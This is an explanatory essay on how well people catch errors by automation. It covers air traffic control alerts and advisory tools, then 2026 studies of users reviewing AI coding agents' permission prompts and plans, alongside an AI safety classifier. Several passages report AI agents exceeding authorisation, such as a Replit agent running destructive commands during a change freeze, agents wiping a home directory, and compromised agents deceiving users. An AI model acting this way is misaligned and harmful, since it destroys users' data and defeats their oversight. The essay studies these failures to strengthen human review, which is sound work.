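In recordings from US control rooms, controllers made no audible response to about half of the conflict alerts they received. None of those alerts led to an operational error, which is roughly the FAA's term for a breach of the separation minimum that air traffic control should have prevented. Many of them required no action, so the lack of a response in the log doesn't by itself show that controllers were ignoring the software.

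Unlike the experiments, live operations involve real aircraft, people who have used the same software for years, and errors at their natural rate. But nobody plants bad advice in live traffic, so the records rarely show how a controller would respond to a dangerous mistake. Most of the records also concern alerts, which point out a problem without proposing a solution, so they can show whether controllers keep paying attention to frequent alerts but not how well they check a machine's plans.

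### Alerts that got no answer

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, 2007) matched voice recordings to 607 conflict alerts. They counted anything a controller said to a pilot or another controller that dealt with the conflict, before or after the alert. Controllers said nothing relevant for 144 of 231 en route alerts (62%) and 167 of 376 alerts in the busier airspace around airports (44%). The researchers' conference paper *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gives these percentages as estimates of the nuisance alert rate.

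A voice recording does not capture a controller glancing at two aircraft and seeing that they are fine. If a controller has cleared one aircraft to climb to a level 1,000 feet below another, software that projects the climb beyond that level will raise an alert, but the controller has no reason to speak. Allendoerfer and colleagues found other innocent explanations too. About half of the aircraft in the en route alerts were special cases, such as military flights in reserved airspace or training flights whose manoeuvres the controller had agreed beforehand. And 31% of en route alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for anything the controller did after the alert to have ended them, because it takes at least 20 seconds for a controller to recognise a problem and tell the pilot, and for the aircraft to respond.

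Some controllers may not have seen or heard the alert. Neither the recordings nor the good outcomes show whether a controller missed an alert or checked it silently. By the rule of three, 311 unanswered alerts without an operational error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%.

Estimating a catch rate from such records would be harder still. Suppose one alert in 1,000 concerns a real danger that the controller hasn't noticed. To show that controllers miss fewer than 10% of these dangers, researchers would need 30 cases with no misses. That would take about 30,000 alerts, and researchers would also have to identify the 30 real dangers among them.

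The timing of the responses is more informative. Of the aircraft that got a response, 67% got it before the alert sounded, so controllers were still finding conflicts themselves. When the first response came after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for a warning about the other aircraft and 88 seconds for an instruction such as a turn. Allendoerfer and colleagues take this to mean that controllers usually watch a situation develop before they act. In the only three cases where the first response was an instruction clearly aimed at the conflict, the median delay was 4 seconds. This is consistent with controllers sorting alerts by urgency, though three cases are very few.

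Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that as many as 87% of en route conflict alerts and 81% of the others gave controllers no useful information. These figures combine the alerts that came after a controller had already acted with those that got no response. The researchers compare the figures with research suggesting that people do better to ignore an alarm that is right less than 70% of the time. But this comparison mixes redundant alerts with wrong ones. An alert about a real conflict that the controller has already dealt with is still correct, and the same alert could be valuable to a controller who had missed the conflict.

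### Whether false alerts made controllers slower

People may stop responding to an alarm that is often false, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Dismissing the machine's output in this way is the opposite of reflexively approving it, but in both cases the person relies on a long run of similar events instead of judging the new one. Allendoerfer and colleagues based their warning about this effect on studies in other fields, because their own data couldn't show it.

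In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues used radar tracks around 495 en route conflict alerts to examine whether frequent false alerts made controllers less responsive to true ones. They judged 45% of the alerts false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them later. As in the FAA study, controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert.

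A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives slightly different totals (497 alerts, 47% false) and reports that the alerts came from five facilities, which is a small number to compare. Even the lowest false alert rate was more than a quarter, so the study can't show how controllers treat an alarm that is nearly always right.

The two research teams also counted responses differently. Wickens and colleagues looked for a change in an aircraft's path. In the FAA recordings, controllers gave a spoken warning about other traffic to 91% of the aircraft they responded to, but gave an instruction to only about a third. A study of radar tracks would probably count many of those warnings as no response.

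Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, while Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the alert software substantially. Wickens and colleagues have the better evidence on whether false alerts made controllers miss true ones, because they tested it. They did find one weakness in conflicts where the paths were hard to visualise, which are the ones where a controller most needs help. Controllers depended more on the software to point out these conflicts but were less ready to act on its alerts.

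False alert rates can be far higher than in these US centres. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 alerts from 11 months of operations in West African upper airspace and classified 313 as false, so a controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA, 2025) says nuisance alerts have led some air traffic providers to switch off their safety systems completely.

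### Controllers with landing advice

Few published studies count the advisories that controllers accept and reject on live traffic. NASA came close to producing such a count in 1996, when controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth used a tool that recommended a runway for each arriving aircraft and a landing order. If the tool suggested a runway other than the usual one, the suggestion stayed on the display until the controller accepted or rejected it.

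The controllers used the tool in 25 rush periods. *Operational Test Results of the Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool* (Davis, Sanford and colleagues, 1997) reports that the airport handled over 13% more traffic, with no adverse effect on safety or workload. *The Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool (pFAST) Human Factors Operational Assessment* (Lee and Sanford, 1998) describes adherence to the tool's advice as very positive and refers to separate engineering papers for the data. Controllers rated the tool 7.82 out of 10, but nearly all of them were on a team that had helped develop it.

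Controllers still complained about some of the landing sequences. Lee and Sanford point out that the software knew about aircraft outside the controller's view, so advice that looked wrong to a controller may have been better for the airport as a whole. In such a case, it would be a mistake to count the controller's rejection as a caught error.

### Airline staff with weather routes

A later NASA trial did count acceptances, but airline staff made most of the decisions. The tool, Dynamic Weather Routes, looked for aircraft on detours around bad weather and proposed shorter routes, usually when one would save at least five minutes. In July 2012, American Airlines' operations centre in Fort Worth began using it on live flights.

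*Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) describes how a proposal became a new route. An airline coordinator opened it, changed it if necessary, printed it and carried it to the dispatcher responsible for the flight. If the dispatcher agreed, the crew could ask for the route by radio, and the air traffic controller decided whether to approve it.

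The table gives their results for the first three months and the totals through November 2013 from McNally (2013), in *Dynamic Weather Routes*:

| | July–October 2012 | July 2012–November 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with a proposed route | 637 | 6,112 |
| Evaluated by airline staff | 156 | 1,361 |
| Accepted, sometimes with changes | 71 | 808 |
| Rejected | 18 | 104 |
| Cancelled without a verdict | 67 | 449 |

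Over the longer period, staff accepted 59% of the routes they evaluated, counting cancelled routes as not accepted. Leaving out cancelled routes raises the rate to 89%. Cancelling was meant for routes that might become acceptable later, so it is unclear which of these two figures better reflects what staff thought of the advice. The rate falls to 13% if the total includes proposals that nobody evaluated, mainly for lack of staff.

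Staff rejected routes mainly for crossing streams of arriving aircraft, clashing with official reroutes, passing too close to the weather or entering crowded sectors. By design, the software didn't filter out routes through the arrival sectors, because those sectors are sometimes quiet enough to use. So the reviewers added knowledge the software lacked, and some of their rejections probably stopped unworkable plans.

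The trial also included a partial audit of the routes staff approved. The airline had agreed not to request routes that would enter a sector within 30 minutes if that sector was over capacity or would be when the aircraft arrived. Of 83 routes that staff accepted, including 12 they had started themselves, three broke this rule. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how often staff caught bad routes, because the researchers don't say how many of the routes staff turned down would have broken the rule.

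Acceptance by the airline also did not guarantee a reroute. McNally, Sheth and colleagues could attribute only 11 reroutes to the tool in the first three months. Some accepted routes never became requests, and others lost their value while people coordinated them. In one case the saving shrank from 2.9 minutes to 1.2 before the aircraft turned. A later paper on the trial, also called *Dynamic Weather Routes*, reports that the tool saved 3,290 minutes on 526 flights between January 2013 and September 2014.

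### Dispatchers with contrail-avoiding plans

Contrails, the clouds that form behind aircraft, can trap heat, and flight planning software can route aircraft around the air where they form. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which American Airlines tested such routing on its flights from the United States to Europe between January and May 2025. For 1,232 flights, dispatchers saw one contrail-avoiding plan beside one or more ordinary plans. They released the contrail-avoiding plan for 190 flights (15.4%), and 112 of those flew it as planned.

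The plans reduced contrails, which was their main purpose. An automated system using satellite images found 62% less contrail per kilometre behind the 112 flights than behind the control group. The 112 flights were not randomly selected, but the predicted reduction was still 49% when their plans were compared with the ordinary plans for the same flights. Fuel use did not differ detectably.

The dispatchers chose other plans for reasons that included turbulence and a dislike of mid-flight climbs and descents. Participation was voluntary, and dispatchers differed widely in how often they used the contrail-avoiding plans. A feature that helped them follow the usual North Atlantic tracks also didn't work with those plans.

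Dispatchers said they used the contrail-avoiding plans less when they were busy. If they ignored one, they still had an ordinary plan ready to release. In the MUFASA simulations, accepting advice was the quickest way to deal with a conflict, and controllers accepted more of it in heavy traffic. In both cases, busy people seem to have favoured the option that took less work. NASA's controllers also accepted fewer solutions when they had to read them out by voice. If this pattern is general, a heavy workload will raise the approval rate where approving is easiest and lower it where ignoring the advice is easiest.

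The trial also shows that a reviewer can make a good plan worse. The display showed a top-down view of the areas to avoid but not their altitudes. In two or three cases, a dispatcher adjusted a contrail-avoiding plan and sent the flight through the region it was meant to avoid. Someone reading a log of approvals and changes might count those edits as signs of careful review.

### How far AI goes in air traffic control

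In January 2026, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues wrote in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in use anywhere automates controllers' decisions. They described ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that was not yet in operation, as the closest. They also wrote that today's tools predict paths and conflicts without suggesting what to do. That is too broad as a history of the field, since NASA's landing tool was advising controllers on live traffic in 1996. However, no trial described here let software instruct live traffic without a controller.

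Carvell and colleagues work on Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. They tested two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, in a simulator on exercises from the first course that NATS trainees take, set in a fictional sector. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for the best set of paths by repeatedly adjusting them. Neither agent had to speak to pilots, and the human in the loop was an examiner, not a controller approving the agent's proposals. The tests therefore did not measure how well a controller would catch the agents' mistakes.

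Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exam exercises. NATS instructors watched the exercises and graded the agent's safety, controlling, planning and coordination with other sectors. A certified assessor then judged each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A human trainee has to be satisfactory in every area to pass. In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. By August 2025, a revised Hawk was satisfactory in everything except safety.

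The assessor noted that Hawk kept all the aircraft far enough apart, but issued one unsafe clearance and failed six times to "ensure" separation. To ensure separation, a controller has to leave aircraft on paths that will stay safe even if no further instruction reaches them. An agent that lets two aircraft converge and then turns one away in time avoids a loss of separation but doesn't ensure separation, because a radio failure could have blocked the instruction to turn. An operational record that counted only losses of separation would have shown no faults by Hawk.

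At least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded runs by trainees and machine agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading people. So experts can recognise good controlling by a machine, but any one instructor's verdict on a borderline plan is uncertain.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, another agent linked to the project, whose search is meant to include the missing kind of safety. Mallard is designed to simulate each possible manoeuvre before choosing one, including what would happen if aircraft received no instructions for 15 minutes. It relies on aircraft following fixed, well-spaced routes. Kent and colleagues have so far tested it in simplified simulations and discussed its decisions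 with UK controllers.

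## How people review the actions of AI agents

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how many of 1,053 paid testers would stop a dangerous command. Partway through each tester's session with a coding agent, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one. The software never ran the dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Anthropic's classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these figures to explain why it was about to make auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers.

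### The experiment with a planted command

A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about what they approved.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

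| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the catch rate only slightly, from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

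Catch rates need to be read alongside false rejection rates, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic does not report false rejection rates for this experiment. In tests it published in March 2026, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. That is worse than the 11% it missed in the August experiment, although 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

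The testers' d′ also depends on how often they refused harmless prompts. If they refused about 3% of them, which is roughly how often Claude Code users refuse any prompt, their d′ would be about 0.8, compared with 3.6 for the careful reviewer in the earlier example. That would mean the testers were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones as well as reluctant to refuse, perhaps because many didn't read the commands.

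With 1,053 testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. It is much less certain that people at work would behave as the testers did. A tester who approves the deletion of a made-up database loses nothing, whereas a programmer could lose a week's work, so people may be more careful with their own code. The testers also knew less about the tasks. In the branch deletion from the worked example, a stranger doing a vendor's task doesn't know whether "old branches" meant only the local copies, as the programmer would.

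Other parts of the experiment probably made the testers look better than ordinary users. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, and these commands were clearly dangerous, while a real mistake may look routine. It is also unclear how much programming the testers did for a living, since Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text and "developers" in a chart caption.

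Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the experiment can't show how the failures were distributed among testers. The result would be about the same if one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none, or if every tester read one prompt in seven. An employer could fix the problem by choosing reviewers carefully in the first case, but not in the second.

### Catches in long sessions

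Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's performance did not change with session length.

People may get worse at reviewing as they answer more prompts, but the testers who had already answered 50 may also have been less careful from the start. Someone who approves without reading gets through prompts quickly, and so is more likely to have answered many of them before the dangerous one appears. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random, or how many testers each percentage is based on.

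Even if each person's catch rate falls, tiredness may not be the cause, because a tester who sees fifty harmless prompts in a row also learns to expect another harmless one.

### Users who switch the prompts off

Outside the experiment, the approval rate that Anthropic reported rose from 93% in March to 97% in August. If the company calculated both figures the same way, the refusal rate fell by more than half. Better models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have become less attentive.

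Most of the remaining refusals probably have little to do with danger. Suppose 1% of prompts are dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those. Out of 1,000 prompts, users would refuse 30, but only one or two of those refusals would stop something dangerous.

The approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see, and many users have arranged to see fewer of them:

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
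- 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Some of the rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly half had given the agent almost unlimited permission. Otherwise, about a quarter of active users had.

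These users may still check the agent's work in other ways. A programmer who approves an edit unread may plan to read all the changes together later. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a similar mix, with the amount of checking depending on risk, trust, time pressure and the importance of the task.

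The 13.6% measures only one of the points where a programmer can catch mistakes. A later review may work better for an ordinary edit, because the programmer can see the finished change. But it doesn't help if a command has already sent a password to a stranger.

Anthropic also took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had an AI model grade the severity of any harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

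This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those working on live databases may have preferred manual approval because their work was riskier. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If the systems flag more trivial events in auto mode, the share of serious ones falls even when the amount of harm stays the same.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to favour auto mode, which makes the product more convenient and lets the agent work for longer. But the company also published less flattering results, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured what testers typically did, not what a careful reviewer could do.

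### Why rejecting 39% of plans is not a catch rate

Claude Code users reject plans at 13 times the rate they reject permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. They probably do, since plans are written in ordinary language and disagreeing with one takes some engagement.

Nobody has counted how many of the rejected or approved plans were wrong. Rejecting a plan normally means telling the agent to keep planning, so a rejection is often just the next step in a conversation.

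Bad proposals are also more common in plans than in prompts. An agent writing the first draft of a plan has to interpret a vague request and will often get something wrong, whereas most commands carry out work the user has already agreed to. Even a reviewer who was equally careful with both would therefore reject more plans. To find out whether users catch errors in plans, someone would have to plant errors in them, as Anthropic did with the dangerous commands.

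Involving users in planning may still prevent some problematic actions. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around plans, but when such an action became visible, people using those strategies did not improve as much at stopping it. Agreeing on a plan seems to have helped mainly by changing what the agent did, and less by making people better at catching its mistakes.

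### Other measurements from 2026

Several smaller studies included a much higher proportion of planted bad actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions in scenarios involving email, documents and purchasing. Half of the actions were unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself seems wrong.

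The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe actions, so they caught 45%. They also refused 10 of 120 harmless ones. Like the invoice file, two thirds of the unsafe actions in the study could be recognised only with knowledge of earlier steps. A conventional prompt didn't show those steps, so even an attentive reviewer would have had to guess. Volunteers with more informative displays caught more of the unsafe actions.

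In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those it required. They spent an average of about 8 seconds per action.

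In the October 2026 experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. The four experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of proposals that were bad | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% | 8% |
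| Yan, approval of every action | 34 non-developers | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 33% with hidden defects, 33% with obvious ones | 39% | Not applicable |

Reviewers in the experiments by Hossain and Yan each approved about 73% of all actions they saw, but their catch rates differed by 15 percentage points.

Reviewers had the lowest catch rate in the experiment where bad proposals were rarest, as research on searching for rare targets would predict. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, displays, reviewers and the subtlety of the errors, so the gap can't be attributed to rarity alone. The pattern still suggests that the higher catch rates are optimistic for ordinary work, where far fewer than a third of an agent's actions should be bad.

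Deliberate deception is even harder to catch. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only a small minority noticed anything unusual. Warnings that interrupted the work helped somewhat, but most people still noticed nothing. The study measured whether people reported a suspicion, which is easier than stopping the agent.

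### Reports of lost and leaked files

Experiments measure how often people approve bad actions, but not what happens to users' files afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home directory, because the command line treats that symbol as shorthand for the directory.

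Zhong and colleagues judged that the user's review, or its absence, contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and 6 reports fell into both groups. "YOLO" in the title, short for "you only live once", is a nickname for the setting that approves everything.

A programmer who turned off the approval prompts could in principle turn them back on, but even someone who reads every word of a prompt may have no way to tell what the command will do. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment had similar trouble with automation that did more than they expected.

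The reports can't be used to calculate how often users catch bad commands. When a user refuses one, there is usually nothing to report, so the collection consists almost entirely of failures. People are also more likely to write about a wiped drive than a lost scratch file. After the researchers had labelled 100 reports by hand, an AI agent did the first round of labelling and the researchers reviewed its work. Whoever does the labelling, deciding whether a user's review "contributed" to an accident is a matter of judgement.

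The reports show that users may get little warning. In 68% of the harmful cases and attacks where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of agent incidents, adds that as agents become more autonomous, users have fewer chances to intervene before an action takes effect. In one of its examples, a Replit coding agent ran destructive commands on a live system during an explicit freeze on changes. The user had in effect already refused those commands, but only by instructing the agent, and nothing in the software enforced the instruction.

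### Supervising a customer service agent at Alibaba

Alibaba is one of the few companies to have run a randomised trial of people supervising an AI agent at work. The trial ran from August 15 to 31, 2024, with 647 customer service workers on its shopping platform Taobao. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

The company randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that answered customers with standard problems. These workers still handled more difficult chats themselves, while the other 345 handled all chats themselves. This was management by exception, because the agent kept talking to the customer unless the worker took over. A monitoring algorithm also called the worker in when it detected a problem.

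The agent made standard chats 16.8% shorter, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. But the average rating for these chats was 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Random assignment makes these results fairly reliable, although only 17% of chats in the trial received a rating.

The researchers then compared the agent's chats with similar ones that a person had handled from start to finish:

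| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Algorithm flagged an unhappy customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 percentage points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker took over before any alert | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points fewer, but could be chance | 0.52 lower |
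| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

When the agent couldn't solve the problem, workers rescued the chat, though it took some extra time. They did much worse when the algorithm alerted them that a customer was frustrated. Those alerts tended to come late in the conversation, and workers then replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution.

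Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought these chats were beyond saving. This is plausible, but some of the chats may really have been beyond saving. The researchers matched chats on customer, worker and type of problem, but a chat joined the "unhappy customer" group only after it had gone badly, while the ordinary chats used for comparison included many that had gone well. Some of the gap in ratings would therefore remain even if workers had done everything right.

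The apparent benefit of stepping in early has the same problem, because workers may have taken over sooner in chats that were easier to rescue. To show that timing matters, Alibaba would have to randomly choose some alerts to send earlier.

The trial also doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody established which chats needed a person. Workers took over on their own initiative in 12.3% of chats, which could be most of the cases that needed it or only a few. Customers were clearly less satisfied with many of the chats in which nobody intervened. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's style of communication, since those customers were no more likely to come back.

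Workers seem to have turned their attention elsewhere, as participants may have in some of the air traffic experiments. They handled about three chats at once on average. Those with an agent switched away less often from the chats they were handling themselves, and the ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. The agent dates from 2024 and today's models are far more capable, but a supervisor with several customers waiting still has to divide attention among them.

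### How far the control-room findings carry over

Research on aviation and air traffic control has produced some worrying results, such as experienced pilots agreeing to faulty plans, and some reassuring ones, such as controllers rejecting altitudes meant for traffic going the other way. These jobs differ from using AI agents in ways that mostly make the worrying results more relevant to users of agents and the reassuring ones less relevant, though there are exceptions.

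Air traffic controllers have to train and pass assessments before they handle traffic, while anyone can install a coding agent. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. Only 6 beginners and 7 advanced programmers took part, so these figures are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, and the technical experts studied by Li and colleagues were no better than other people at noticing a compromised agent. Controllers' success at spotting obvious errors is therefore a poor guide to what an untrained user will spot. Even trained pilots missed faults, so the warnings apply more strongly to untrained users.

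A controller also has a radar display that shows where the aircraft are, independently of what the software recommends. A user looking at a permission prompt often sees only the command and the agent's own description of it. People in air traffic simulations had trouble catching failures after they lost track of the traffic. This finding applies even more to a user who has let an agent work alone for an hour, since they may never have known the state of the files.

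Users have one advantage here, because they know what they meant. Anthropic found that in most of the classifier's misses that it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The user could have corrected that mistake immediately.

The control-room figures are less applicable to users of agents, who have no agreed standard of error as firm as the separation minimum. In Yan's experiment, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, so Yan counted these approvals as failures to block an unauthorised action. But many participants may have been glad of the help. Excluding that action raises the catch rate from 60% to 68%.

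In principle, the control-room findings are also less applicable here because a permission prompt can usually wait, while an advisory can't. Yet people in Yan's experiment took about 8 seconds per action, not much longer than MUFASA's controllers. Users feel pressure from the number of prompts and from wanting to finish the job, so findings about heavy workloads may apply better to them than findings about deadlines.

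Controllers have a legal duty to keep aircraft apart, and an investigation may follow if they fail. Most people who use an agent have no comparable duty to study each prompt, although their employer may still blame them for a deleted database. The reassuring findings come from people with strong professional reasons to check, so they are less applicable to most users of agents. But responsibility doesn't guarantee good review. Alibaba's workers remained responsible for completing the agent's chats and still put less effort into some of them.

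The warnings about complacency apply more strongly to people reviewing agents' actions because feedback can be slower. An air traffic controller can see within minutes whether an instruction worked, while a programmer may not discover a deleted file for weeks. In the harmful cases and attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, users noticed immediately in 83% of those where it was known whether they had. The true share is probably lower, because people can't report what they never notice.

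Feedback may help people only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did something correctly in between. The second figure covers just six people. If the pattern is real, a single success from the agent undid much of the effect of the failure.

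Programmers can undo many of an agent's edits with a few keystrokes, and reviewing those as carefully as a controller reviews a turn would waste time. The control-room findings apply less to this kind of work. But in the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 40% of the harm from mishandled files was permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and only 31% was easy to undo. Approval matters even more for an irreversible command than it does in air traffic control, because a controller who accepts a bad turn often has several minutes to notice and correct it, while a programmer who approves the wrong deletion may be unable to reverse it.

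## Interface features that help or hinder review

How well reviewers catch bad proposals depends partly on what the screen shows and which answers it allows. Many interface tests measure only how often people accept a proposal or how much they like the display. A feature helps oversight if reviewers stop more bad proposals without rejecting more good ones, or if they do equally well in less time.

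### Letting the reviewer change the proposal

Editing lets a reviewer keep the sound part of a flawed proposal. It also makes them work with the details, where they may notice a problem they would miss at a glance.

In a NASA simulation reported in 2008, software proposed route changes to 12 airline pilots whose aircraft were in conflict with others. Each pilot handled 16 conflicts with a fixed proposal, 16 with a proposal and an editing tool, and 16 with the tool alone. The pilots then rated each resulting route, and a low rating meant that they would at least probably contact air traffic control about it. They gave low ratings to about 30% of the fixed proposals and 20% of the routes they built from scratch, but to only 8% of the routes when they could edit a proposal.

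The 8% improvement shows that editing made pilots happier with sound advice, not that it helped them catch errors. Ligda, Johnson and colleagues report in *Pilot Confidence with ATC Automation using Cockpit Situation Display Tools* that the simulation contained no uncertainty, so the software's predictions were always right and there were no errors to catch. When pilots explained their low ratings, about half of their comments concerned efficiency and 22% concerned safety.

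Practice may account for some of the improvement, since the fixed proposals always came first. The researchers also excluded five of the original 17 pilots because they had not mastered the display in training, so the results come from pilots who were good at using it.

Letting reviewers edit a coding agent's plan seems to encourage more thorough comments, but review takes longer. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), 16 developers reviewed one plan in an agent's ordinary plan mode and another in a system that let them edit the text, comment on particular passages, reject assumptions and add tests. They made 83 separate requests with the new system and 54 in the ordinary mode. With the new system, they corrected or added required behaviour 15 times instead of 7, and asked for tests or other evidence 20 times instead of 6. Reviewing and revising, including the agent's revision time,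 took an average of 18.0 minutes instead of 8.2.

The developers did no better on a quiz about the plan and the code, yet they were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan unsupervised. That could be a problem if their confidence grew faster than their understanding. Felder and colleagues planted no errors, so they could not measure what share of errors the developers would catch. All 32 approved plans led to code that passed the researchers' tests, but so did 16 runs with no plan. The tests were therefore too easy to show whether the extra review had improved anything.

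Reviewers can also introduce errors when they edit plans, as some airline dispatchers did when they adjusted contrail-avoiding plans. Software can catch some of these errors by rechecking the edited plan.

### Showing which choices are safe

A controller who sees only a recommended heading has to work out whether it is safe. A solution space display shows which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict, so the controller can see where the recommendation falls and what the alternatives are. MUFASA's ring of coloured segments was one such display.

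The geometry is fairly simple. Suppose a controller wants to turn aircraft A, and aircraft B is nearby at the same altitude:

1. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles around B. A must stay out of it.
2. From A, draw the two lines that just touch the circle. If A's motion relative to B points between these lines, A will enter the circle.
3. A's relative motion is its own velocity minus B's. Shifting the wedge between the lines by B's velocity therefore turns it into a map of the headings and speeds at which A itself would come too close.
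4. Repeat this for the other aircraft, and keep only the speeds that A can actually fly.

The resulting diagram is a ring crossed by triangles. An arrow shows aircraft A's current heading and speed, and if its tip lies inside a triangle, there is a conflict. Each side of a triangle makes an angle of arcsin(5/*d*) with the line from A to the other aircraft, where *d* is the distance between them in miles. That angle is 30 degrees at 10 miles but about 7 degrees at 40, so a wide triangle means the other aircraft is close.

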